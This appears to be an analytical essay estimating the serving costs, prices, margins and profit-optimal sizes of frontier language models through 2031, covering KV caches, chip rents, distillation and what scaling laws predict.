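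Attention adds proportionally less to the cost of larger models because their parameters account for more of the work. If the work of attention grows with the square root of active parameters, reading a 500,000-token document with conventional attention would cost about 16% more than the formula gives for a model with 100 trillion active parameters, but 140% more for the 2026 model. So the $0.79 figure depends on newer kinds of attention, which compress or skip most of the earlier text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro needs only 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token with a million tokens of context, even though it has more active parameters.

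### How the KV cache grows

The cost of output depends heavily on the size of the KV cache. In each layer, a model saves "keys" and "values" for every token, which are lists of numbers that later tokens consult. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405B model has eight pairs of these per layer. With 128 numbers in each list, that comes to

2 × 8 × 128 × 126 ≈ 258,000 numbers per token

or about 260 kilobytes (KB) at one byte each. A conversation of a million tokens would fill 260 gigabytes, 40% of the memory in an eight-chip H100 server.

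V4 Pro's cache takes only about 5 KB per token. DeepSeek alternates layers that merge every 4 tokens into one entry with layers that merge every 128. Each entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value. With about 30 layers of each kind, the cache averages roughly 4,000 numbers per token, plus an index for finding the relevant entries. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of a conventional one with eight key-value pairs per layer in 16-bit format, which also works out to 5 KB.

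Nesov guesses that the cache per token grows with the square root of active parameters. A list of numbers represents each token, and the tables in each layer have roughly as many rows and columns as the list has entries, so doubling the list's length quadruples the parameters. He finds it reasonable for the cache per token to stay a few times as long as the list, because the cache passes information from one token to another.

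To set the scale, he divides each model's cache by the square root of its active parameters. Llama 3 405B comes out at 0.4 bytes, which he considers more than a model needs. V4 Pro comes out at 0.02, and he suspects that DeepSeek gave up some quality to make long contexts cheap. Two other open models fall in between: Google's Gemma 4 31B at 0.12 to 0.19 and Inkling at 0.22. He settles on 0.2 for frontier models:

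cache per token = 0.2 bytes × √N

There is little evidence for Nesov's rule that the cache grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Meta used eight key-value pairs per layer in all three sizes of Llama 3, so the cache grew only with the number of layers, which rose from 32 in the 8B model to 126 in the 405B model. The cache therefore grew about fourfold for 50 times the parameters, while the square root rule would give sevenfold. DeepSeek's cache shrank as its models grew. Erdil estimated DeepSeek-V3's cache at about 60 KB per token, 12 times V4 Pro's. Attention design has so far affected cache size more than the size of the model has, and Nesov's rule may well overestimate the caches of very large models.

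### Output tokens in 2026

Nesov assumes that a model accepts up to a million tokens of context and that the average request uses half that. He also assumes eight bits per parameter, rather than the four he used for his memory ceilings, because he expects companies to favor quality in their largest models. The calculation below is for the 2026 model, which has 10 trillion total parameters and runs on one GB300 rack.

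1. The cache takes 0.2 × √(1.3 × 10^12) bytes, or about 230 KB per token. A request of 500,000 tokens therefore has a cache of 115 gigabytes.
2. The parameters take up 10 of the rack's 21 terabytes. About as much again is available for caches, enough for 87 requests.
3. On each pass, the chips read all the parameters once for everyone. Each request's share is 10 terabytes divided by 87, another 115 gigabytes. With its own cache, a request accounts for 230 gigabytes of reading per pass.
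4. At three tokens per pass, a million tokens take 333,000 passes and 7.7 × 10^16 bytes of reading.
5. A GB300 chip reads 8 terabytes per second at best. At 70% of that, the reading takes 3.8 chip-hours and costs $12.50.

So an output token costs 16 times as much as an input token, and even more at the end of a long conversation. A request with a million tokens has twice the cache but the same share of the parameters, so its output costs $18.80 per million tokens.

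Nesov applied the same method to Claude Opus 4.8, guessing that it has 650 billion active parameters and runs on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at $1.23 per chip-hour. He estimated a cost of $0.57 for input and $9 for output. Opus 4.8 would therefore cost more than 70% as much as Mythos 5 at half the assumed size, because the older chips do less work per dollar.

### The models of 2028 and 2031

Output costs more on a chain of several systems, because fewer requests share each reading of the parameters. If P systems with M bytes of memory each hold W bytes of parameters, and a request's cache takes K bytes, the request accounts for

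K × (1 + P × W / (P × M − W))

bytes of reading per pass. For the 2028 model, with 240 trillion parameters on four Rubin Ultra racks, K is 281 gigabytes and the fraction is 4.8. A request's share of the parameters is nearly five times as large as its own cache, and the total is 1.6 terabytes.

By 2031, the hardware has more memory, and Nesov puts the model on three second-year Feynman systems with 1,100 terabytes each. (His memory ceilings assumed 740 terabytes, but he raised the figure after a new AMD chip showed that more memory could fit beside each die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic.) The fraction falls to 2.2. The cache per token is 2.5 times as large as in 2028, but the amount of data read per request is only 1.4 times as large.

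Because Nvidia plans to put more dies in each chip, Nesov prices the later hardware by the die. A GB300 has two.

| Model | Active parameters | Cache per token | Price per die-hour | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.3 trillion | 230 KB | $1.65 | $0.79 | $12.5 |
| 2028 | 7.9 trillion | 560 KB | $2.97 | $2.5 | $46 |
| 2031 | 48 trillion | 1.4 MB | $3.87 | $12.3 | $67 |

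Output therefore costs 18 times as much as input in 2028 and 5.5 times as much in 2031. Between those years, the number of active parameters grows sixfold and the cost of input rises fivefold, but the cost of output rises by less than half. The square-root rule only partly explains why output costs rise more slowly. From 2026 to 2028, when the model outgrows a single rack, the cost of output rises slightly faster than the cost of input.

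The 2026 row uses rents from late 2025, about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, and the other rows use $15.6 billion. At the higher rent, the 2026 model's token costs would be $0.95 and $15.

Nesov also assumes that a gigawatt of new chips will rent for the same as a gigawatt of old ones. By that assumption, a Rubin die should cost about 1.3 times as much per hour as a GB300 die, because it needs about 1.3 times the power. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of owning a chip at $3.61 for Rubin and $2.31 for GB300, a ratio of nearly 1.6. If later generations are similarly expensive, his costs for 2028 and 2031 are about 20% too low.

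His forecast for the chips themselves looks cautious by comparison. He expects input to cost 61 cents per trillion active parameters in 2026, 31 cents in 2028 and 26 cents in 2031. The 18% improvement from 2028 to 2031 is far slower than the 1.4x a year he uses elsewhere for the price-performance of computing.

### 100 trillion active parameters

Nesov hasn't priced a model with 100 trillion active parameters, but his method extends to one. On second-year Feynman chips, processing a million input tokens would take 2 × 10^20 operations and 6.6 die-hours, and would cost about $26.

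The cost of output is harder to estimate. The square-root rule gives a cache of 2 megabytes per token, or 1 terabyte for a request of 500,000 tokens. At 30x sparsity the model has 3 quadrillion total parameters, and the cost depends on how many bits each parameter takes.

Stored at four bits each, the parameters fill 1,500 terabytes. Together, three systems can hold them with 1,800 terabytes left for caches, enough for 1,800 requests at 1 terabyte each. Each system handles 600 requests at a time, so each pass reads 2.5 terabytes of parameters per request, plus the request's 1 terabyte of cache. A million output tokens cost about $106.

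Stored in eight bits each, the parameters fill 3,000 terabytes and need at least three systems, which would leave room for only 300 requests. Four systems have room for 1,400, and each system handles 350 at a time. A request's share of the parameters rises to 8.6 terabytes, and the cost rises to about $290.

The provider could lower the eight-bit cost to about $180 by expanding to six systems, which would have room for 3,600 requests. The chips would still read each parameter once per pass, so the model would slow only from about 49 to 45 tokens per second, before any delay on the extra links.

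On the same hardware, the cost of output rises faster than the size of the model, because the parameters take up memory that would otherwise hold customers' requests. The 2031 model would cost about $38 per million output tokens at four-bit precision, so doubling the active parameters nearly triples the cost. Output costs rise slowly only if memory grows as fast as total parameters.

Feynman is probably the wrong chip generation for this model, because on Nesov's compute path nobody could train it before late 2032. If price-performance improved by 1.4x a year for two more years, the costs would roughly halve, to about $13 for input and $53 for output at four-bit precision.

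### What moves the estimate

This table changes one assumption at a time for the model with 100 trillion active parameters. The starting point is four-bit parameters on three rented Feynman systems.

| Change | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $26 | $106 |
| Requests average 1 million tokens | $26 | $212 |
| Cache per token as large as Llama 3 405B's, for its size | $26 | $212 |
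| Two tokens per pass instead of three | $26 | $159 |
| Eight-bit parameters, four systems | $26 | $290 |
| Eight-bit parameters, six systems | $26 | $182 |
| 40% of peak arithmetic, 50% of peak memory speed | $38 | $148 |
| Owned chips, a third cheaper than rented ones | $17 | $71 |

**Context length.** Most requests today are much shorter than 500,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions. Its median input is 88,000 tokens, and only a few percent of inputs exceed 500,000. At an average context of 88,000 tokens, output on the 2026 model would cost about $2.20 per million tokens instead of $12.50.

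The saving is smaller for the 100-trillion-parameter model. Below about 120,000 tokens of context, reading memory costs less than $26 per million output tokens, but the arithmetic still costs at least $26 because an output token passes through the same parameters as an input token. Nesov expects output to cost at least two or three times as much as input, which here means at least $50 to $75. Compressing the cache as far as DeepSeek does would not lower the cost below the same minimum.

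Most of the text in a coding session is also carried over from earlier turns. A provider can keep the KV cache between turns so that the model doesn't have to reread that text, and the best possible reuse rate in these sessions is about 99%, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Reading 88,000 fresh tokens on the 100-trillion model would cost $2.25. If 99% of them were already cached, reading the rest would cost about 2 cents, and writing the median reply of 413 tokens would cost another 2 or 3 cents.

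Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits makes output cheaper. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million output tokens with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit. Four-bit storage doesn't necessarily make input cheaper. V4 Pro stores its experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, and *DeepSeek-V4* says that current chips do this no faster than pure 8-bit arithmetic. Future chips could do it a third more efficiently. To gain more, developers have to use 4-bit numbers on both sides of the multiplication, which risks losing accuracy.

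**Guessing ahead.** Three tokens per pass is plausible but not guaranteed. If the main model accepts each guessed token 80% of the time, Erdil's formula gives an average of about three tokens for every four guesses. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, warn that the main model may accept two of every three guessed tokens on a benchmark but only 1.5 in real use. Counting the token that the main model adds itself, real use would then yield 2.5 tokens per pass instead of three, which would raise output costs by 20%. They also found that guessing tends to hurt performance when a system serves many users at once, because the chips no longer have spare arithmetic capacity for checking the guesses.

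**Rented or owned chips.** Nesov thinks a large cloud company pays about a third less for its own chips than a tenant pays on a multi-year contract. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $2.31 per hour for an owned GB300, the 2026 model would cost $0.56 and $8.80. Renting at short notice costs far more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes some chips cheaper than the GB300, but even at $5.45 the 2026 model would cost $1.30 and $21.

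### Comparison with Erdil's model

Nesov's formula counts only the time chips spend on arithmetic and reading memory. Erdil's formula also includes the time they spend starting each operation and exchanging results. It then searches for the number of chips and the batch size that give the lowest cost at each speed.

For short requests, the difference is large. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million output tokens on H100 chips at $2 an hour each. This assumes that 54 chips serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second per user. By Nesov's method, reading the parameters for that many users would cost only about $0.22. Most of the rest is the cost of the time chips spend waiting on one another.

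That waiting should matter less for a very large model. Erdil allows about 11 microseconds of fixed delay for each of four exchanges per layer. In a model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, these delays would add about 4 milliseconds to each pass. Reading the memory of a full GB300 rack takes about 52 milliseconds at 70% of peak speed, so the delays would raise the 2026 model's output cost by about 8%. Spreading the model's experts over thousands of chips would add more delay, which makes the Feynman estimates less certain.

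The two methods agree on long contexts. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 360 KB of cache per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token they write, and this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written on H100s. Erdil's calculation is the same as Nesov's, except that it assumes the model doesn't guess tokens ahead and the chips read memory at full speed.

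Context length also explains why Erdil and Nesov get such different ratios of output cost to input cost. Erdil finds that with short contexts, output should cost about three times as much as input, because chips do arithmetic less efficiently when generating output. In Nesov's 2026 case, about half of the output cost comes from rereading half a million tokens of cache. The other half comes from reading the model's parameters, a cost shared by only 87 requests at a time because caches that long leave no room for more.

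### Comparison with measured costs

Nobody outside the companies has measured the cost of running a model as large as Mythos 5, but good measurements exist for smaller ones. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of running V4 Pro on owned GB300 racks, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic for V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters should cost $0.021 per million tokens by Nesov's input formula.

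| Speed per user | Measured cost per million tokens, input and output together | Multiple of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 tokens per second | $0.065 | 3x |
| 111 tokens per second | $0.107 | 5x |
| 157 tokens per second | $0.665 | 32x |

Eight of every nine tokens here are input, so output alone can't easily explain the threefold gap at the lowest speed. Chips probably fall well short of 60% utilization on a model with so few active parameters. Larger models give each chip more arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, so they should come closer to the formula. Still, the measurements suggest that Nesov's input costs are more likely too low than too high.

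The gap is larger for output. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues measured a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens for V4 Pro on GB300 racks at 50 tokens per second. That is about seven times the cost of the arithmetic, whereas Nesov's minimum for output is two or three times. If output also cost seven times the arithmetic on a model with 100 trillion active parameters, it would cost about $190 per million tokens, even with short contexts. That estimate is probably too high, for the same reason as the one for input.

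The table also shows that cost rises steeply with speed. At 200 tokens per second, V4 Pro costs $2.10 per million tokens on GB300 racks, 32 times its cost at 64 tokens per second. No system in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* could reach 200 tokens per second on the long coding sessions. Faster service requires smaller batches, so fewer users share each reading of the parameters. Nesov's figures for the largest models assume roughly 50 to 60 tokens per second, so they don't cover the cost of a faster version.

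Better hardware has lowered the measured cost per token much faster than chip prices alone would suggest. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts R1, which has the same architecture as V3, at $0.59 to $2.18 per million tokens on H100 servers, depending on the speed. At the same speeds, it costs $0.08 to $0.11 on GB200 racks, although a GB200 chip costs 60% more per hour. The racks link more chips with fast connections, so each reading of the parameters serves many more users. The estimates for 2028 and later depend on Nvidia or a rival making a similar improvement again.

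Software improvements also lower the cost of a token, so a model is most expensive to run when it first comes out. At 50 tokens per second per user, B200 servers running V4 Pro produced 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the day the model was released and nearly 500,000 six weeks later.

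## Prices, demand and the case for smaller models

A company that can afford to train a very large model still has to find customers for it. They will compare its price with the prices of smaller models, which keep improving, and with the pay of people who could do the same work.

### What the leading models sell for

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their top generally available models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the same prices for Astra. Fable, which has added safeguards, is sold alongside Mythos at the same price. Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and charged a quarter as much until a promotion ended on November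 30. The prices for Opus and Sonnet below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the price for Luna comes from a September list by OpenAI.

| Developer | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
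| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |

All three companies charge five times as much for output as for input. They charge far less for input already in the KV cache, at $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $0.40 for Astra. For software agents, which reread the same long context at every step, the cache price can matter as much as the headline price.

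### How outsiders estimate margins

A provider's gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the chip time used to serve customers. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's at over 70% in April 2026. In July it put the margin at over 85% for sales through the API, the interface developers use to build on a model. Nesov guesses that SemiAnalysis compares revenue with the rent on all the chips Anthropic could be using to serve customers. Some of those chips may be doing other work, so the true margins would be at least as high as these estimates.

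Nesov estimates that Mythos 5, which launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, costs $0.79 and $12.50 to serve, giving margins of 92% on input and 75% on output. The overall margin depends on how customers use the model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, 98% to 99% of tokens are input. Nesov assumes 98%, with 80% to 95% of that input cached. He also assumes that cached input sells for a tenth of the normal price and costs nothing to serve. An average million tokens then brings in $2.40 to $3.70 and costs $0.29 to $0.40, for a margin of 88% to 89%.

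This agrees with SemiAnalysis, but it is weak evidence that Nesov has the model's size right, because the margin would still be 76% to 78% if Mythos 5 cost twice as much to run. He estimates a margin of 83% to 84% for Opus 4.8 if it has 650 billion active parameters, and 87% to 89% if it has 400 billion.

Recent price cuts have probably reduced these margins. If Fable 5.2 costs as much to serve as Nesov's version of Mythos 5, its lower prices and larger cache discount give a margin of 79% to 84%. At the higher chip rents of mid-2026, the margin is 75% to 81%.

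Nesov suspects that margins are this high partly because chips are scarce, so a lower price would attract requests that Anthropic couldn't serve. With more chips, a developer could earn more by cutting prices and selling more tokens. But the gross profit also has to pay for research and training. At a 50% margin, a company has as much left for those as it spends on serving. Nesov doubts that a company could survive with a margin below 30%.

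### What the models of 2028 and 2031 might cost customers

Nesov assumes that developers will keep charging five times as much for output as for input, and calculates the prices they would need for a given overall margin. The last row below applies his method to a model that has 100 trillion active parameters, stored at four bits each, and runs on the same hardware as the 2031 model.

| Model | Cost, input / output | Price at a 70% margin | Price at a 40% margin |
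| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 (7.9 trillion active) | $2.50 / $46 | $14 / $70 | $7 / $35 |
| 2031 (48 trillion active) | $12.30 / $67 | $30 / $150 | $15 / $75 |
| 100 trillion active | $26 / $106 | about $55 / $275 | about $28 / $138 |

At a 40% margin, the 2028 model's output tokens would sell for less than they cost to produce. Profit on input tokens would have to cover the loss, which works only while customers buy mostly input.

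If developers keep Anthropic's new price for cached input, a fortieth of the normal input price instead of a tenth, they would need to charge about $39 and $195 for the 2031 model to earn 70%. But Nesov's costs include the expense of very long contexts, which developers needn't pass on to everyone. OpenAI, for example, listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 for short contexts, and $20 and $75 for long ones.

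Customers have paid prices like these before. At a 40% margin, the 2031 model would sell for exactly what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.1 in October 2025. GPT-4.5 is a less encouraging precedent, because OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it and stopped selling it to developers within months.

Sales of the 2031 model also have to cover the cost of training it. Renting 11 GW for three months at $15.6 billion per gigawatt per year would cost about $43 billion. At a 70% margin, recovering that would take $61 billion in sales, more than the $45 billion a year that Anthropic's revenue was approaching in May 2026. At a 40% margin, it would take $107 billion, and because each token would sell for half as much, the company would have to sell 3.5 times as many. Training the 100-trillion model on the same chips would cost about $115 billion.

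### Why the best model can stay expensive while AI gets cheaper

The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 60% less per token than Fable 5.1 did and scored higher on ten of the eleven tests in Anthropic's direct comparison of the two. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra, a model less than three months older, on the LifeVal evaluation at about a seventh of the cost.

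Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that refers to training compute, the number of active parameters in a compute-optimal model at that level would fall about 1.7-fold a year. With chips also improving 1.4-fold a year, the cost of reading a token would fall about 2.4-fold a year. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen faster than that, which suggests that later training and imitation of larger models account for part of the drop.

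The price of the best model has not followed that trend. Anthropic cut its top input price from $15 to $5 with Opus 4.5. It then charged more than $20 for Mythos Preview and later $10 for Mythos 5, and Fable 5.2 now costs $8. The top price jumped when Anthropic added a more capable class of model, then fell as the class matured. A company that adds a much larger model in 2031 could raise the top price again, even if every older level of ability has become far cheaper by then.

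The consulting firm Gartner (2026) expects a model with 1 trillion parameters to cost providers over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025. That is roughly a tenfold fall, or about 1.6x a year. Nesov projects a smaller fall from chips alone, with the cost of input per active parameter dropping by a factor of 2.4 between 2026 and 2031. Gartner's forecast also includes better model design, higher chip utilization and specialized hardware. Even a tenfold saving would not offset the 37-fold growth in active parameters that Nesov projects for the largest models. Their input would still cost almost four times as much as today.

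Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass on all of their savings. It also expects total spending to rise, because an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. According to CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking computing costs, Fable 5.2 costs roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, despite the 20% price cut. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A customer choosing between a large model and a small one therefore needs to compare their cost per finished task.

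### What size would earn the most

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask what size of model a company should train if it wants the highest profit. In their theory, each potential customer pays only for a model above some threshold of quality, so a better model can be sold to more people and at a higher price. For a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, that sells t tokens on hardware performing H operations per dollar, the profit is

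t × (ω f(q) − δt) − (6ND + 2Nt) / H

The first bracket is the price of a token, which rises with quality q and falls as the company sells more tokens. The last term is the cost of training and serving the model. ω and δ are constants. Quality is the smaller of aN^α and bD^β, so adding parameters without adding data does not raise quality once the data term is the smaller one.

The result depends on a function f, which describes how much more customers will pay for better models. A parameter γ sets the function's shape. At γ = −1, the price customers accept rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each equal gain in quality adds less to the price than the one before.

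When data is plentiful, the most profitable size grows at most as H^(1/(1+αγ)). With α at about 0.3, the exponent is 1 for γ = 0 and 1.43 for γ = −1. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's figure of 1.37x a year for the growth of H. Over five years, cheaper computing alone would justify a model 5 to 10 times larger, far less than Nesov's 37 times. Better training methods could justify more, but the theory does not settle how much. Its limit on the yearly growth of training spending is 4.1x when γ is exactly 0 but close to 1.4x when γ is very slightly above or below 0. The paper also still contains a drafting note about whether a tighter limit is possible.

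Hao and Merrill conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable at γ = 0, because the rate is 5x a year and the limit is 4.1x. But the 5x is growth in compute, and their limit applies to dollars. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute as it did the year before, spending grows only about 3.6x a year, which is within the limit. So, as long as there is enough data, the paper gives little reason to think training budgets are already too large.

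The outlook for large models is much worse when data runs out, because the most profitable size then depends on the amount of data, and cheaper chips don't increase that size. With Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens and 240 tokens per active parameter, the most profitable model would have about 830 billion active parameters in any year, compared with the 48 trillion he projects for 2031.

The 830 billion figure is surely too low, because Lovelace and colleagues showed in experiments that parameters can partly substitute for data. Still, the theory is right about a problem with the equal split between repeating data and enlarging the model. When a company is short of text, each added parameter improves the model less than the last, but the company pays the full cost of serving it.

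Hao and Merrill also assume that the company has a monopoly, that training data is free and that AI does not help improve AI. Competition could lower the price of a large model or make it more urgent to have one. In their theory, the company sells the same model it trains, but real developers can use a large model to make a small one.

### Longer training and distillation

A developer can make a model smaller and train it on more text. By the constants of Lovelace and colleagues, a model a little over half the compute-optimal size can match it if the developer spends about 18% more compute on training. Each token served then takes 46% less arithmetic. Setting the extra training against the saving gives a break-even point:

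0.18 × 6ND = 0.46 × 2N × t, so t ≈ 1.2D

The smaller model is cheaper overall once customers have used about 1.2 times as many tokens as the larger one would have been trained on. A popular model reaches that point quickly. At Nesov's cost for Mythos 5, $1 billion of chip time processes about 1,300 trillion input tokens, about eight times the 156 trillion he supposes it was trained on.

However, this method needs unused text. For models from 2028 onward, training longer would mean even more passes over the same data, so the benefit would shrink.

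Distillation is a stronger alternative to making models larger. A small model learns to reproduce the probabilities a larger model assigns to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the actual next token alone. The small model can also train on the larger one's worked answers.

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, a month after Fable 5. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, the company described it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Nesov thinks Opus 5 was very likely trained past the compute-optimal point and probably distilled from Mythos 5, because it improved greatly on Opus 4.8 without costing more. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and better reinforcement learning could also explain the improvement.

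If Nesov is right, the largest model may have only weeks or months before a cheaper one from the same company takes much of its business. But a developer can't distill a large model without first building it. He expects companies to keep several sizes on sale, and each new generation to improve the smaller ones at about the same cost and add a larger one.

### When a cheaper model is good enough

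Raffel compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s many people expected passenger planes to keep getting faster, but supersonic flight cost too much for the time it saved, and airliners still look much like the Boeing 747. Language models may likewise reach a point where most people have no use for a better one. Raffel also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built a testing framework before changing two lines of code, and Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

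The developers' advice supports using smaller models for routine work. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office tasks. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol by default. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Gartner advises companies to use small models for frequent, simple tasks and reserve the largest models for difficult, profitable ones.

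The results are more mixed for harder work. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1% and Opus 45.5%, so if both used the same number of tokens, each success would cost almost twice as much with Fable. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. On the same assumption, each success would cost about the same with either model, and Fable would leave the customer with fewer failed jobs to deal with.

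The airliner comparison also misses what a large model can do for a small one. A supersonic jet does nothing to improve a 747.

### Comparison with human pay

A model that writes 50 tokens per second without pausing produces 180,000 output tokens in an hour. If output is 2% of all tokens, as Nesov assumes, the customer pays for 9 million tokens in total. The ranges below cover cache rates from 95% down to 80%.

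| Model and price | One hour of continuous work |
| --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 at current prices | $12–23 |
| 2028 model at a 70% margin | $31–47 |
| 2031 model at a 40% margin | $33–51 |
| 2031 model at a 70% margin | $65–101 |
| 100 trillion active parameters at a 70% margin | $120–185 |

An engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $100 an hour. The 2031 model could cost about the same per hour, and the 100-trillion model could cost more. But an hour of the model's work is not equivalent to an hour of the engineer's. The model writes roughly 135,000 words in an hour, and may finish a week's work or spend the whole hour on a mistaken approach. It also pauses while programs run, which lowers its hourly cost.

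The comparison with a smaller model is more useful to a customer. Suppose the 2031 model costs $80 an hour and a smaller one costs $16. The $64 difference would pay for 38 minutes of the engineer's time, so the larger model is worth using if it saves more than that in checking and repairs. If failure on an hour-long job would take up eight hours of the engineer's time, worth $800, the larger model has to fail 8 percentage points less often to justify its price. If a mistake would cost $1 million, as it might in chip design, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough.

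A developer using the 2031 model for its own research would pay only the cost of running it, about $17 to $34 an hour. That could make the model worth building even if few customers bought it at full price, unless chips were so scarce that the developer could earn more by using them to serve customers.

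## What larger pretraining has added to capability

Whether a larger model is worth its price depends on how much better it performs. Developers usually change size and method together, but two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, come close to isolating the effect of size.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next token. It doesn't predict whether the model can prove a theorem or repair a program. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments, the error is

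L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the error to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86, and raises the typical (geometric average) probability that the model assigns to the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by only 0.05.

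The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), does the same calculation with OpenAI's older scaling law, in which error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Ord argues that in most fields, a method that needed such increases would be considered to scale badly. He adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse because their curve flattens, but the flattening comes from the 1.69, the part of the error that no model can remove. The avoidable part still falls by about 29% in the example above.

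A small reduction in a model's error rate can greatly improve its success on a long task and barely affect a short one. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that fails 2% of steps completes the task 13% of the time, and one that fails 1% completes it 37% of the time. On a one-step task, the same models would succeed 98% and 99% of the time. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some studies find clean trends from small models to large ones, while others find abilities that appear suddenly or get worse with size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says with more confidence that performance tends to improve predictably with each tenfold increase in compute, but it adds that scaling laws predict technical measures and not a model's value to its users.

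### A common scale for ability

Comparing models of different years requires a scale that no single test provides. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from the scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

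Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. But the index reduces uneven abilities to one number, and developers can train for the tests it includes.

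### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model, without the reasoning training it had given o1 and o3-mini. According to The Decoder, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said the model was at the "next order of magnitude" and had improved as much as OpenAI expected. He attributed that step to both more computing power and greater efficiency, so the raw compute may have grown less than tenfold. However, Nesov's guess of 6 × 10^26 FLOPs would be about 30 times GPT-4's compute.

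These scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

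GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons. Its lead was large on questions about obscure facts, as expected, since a larger model can store more of them. It also solved nearly four times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining improved its reasoning too. But o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, solved more than twice as many as GPT-4.5, though it did far worse on factual questions.

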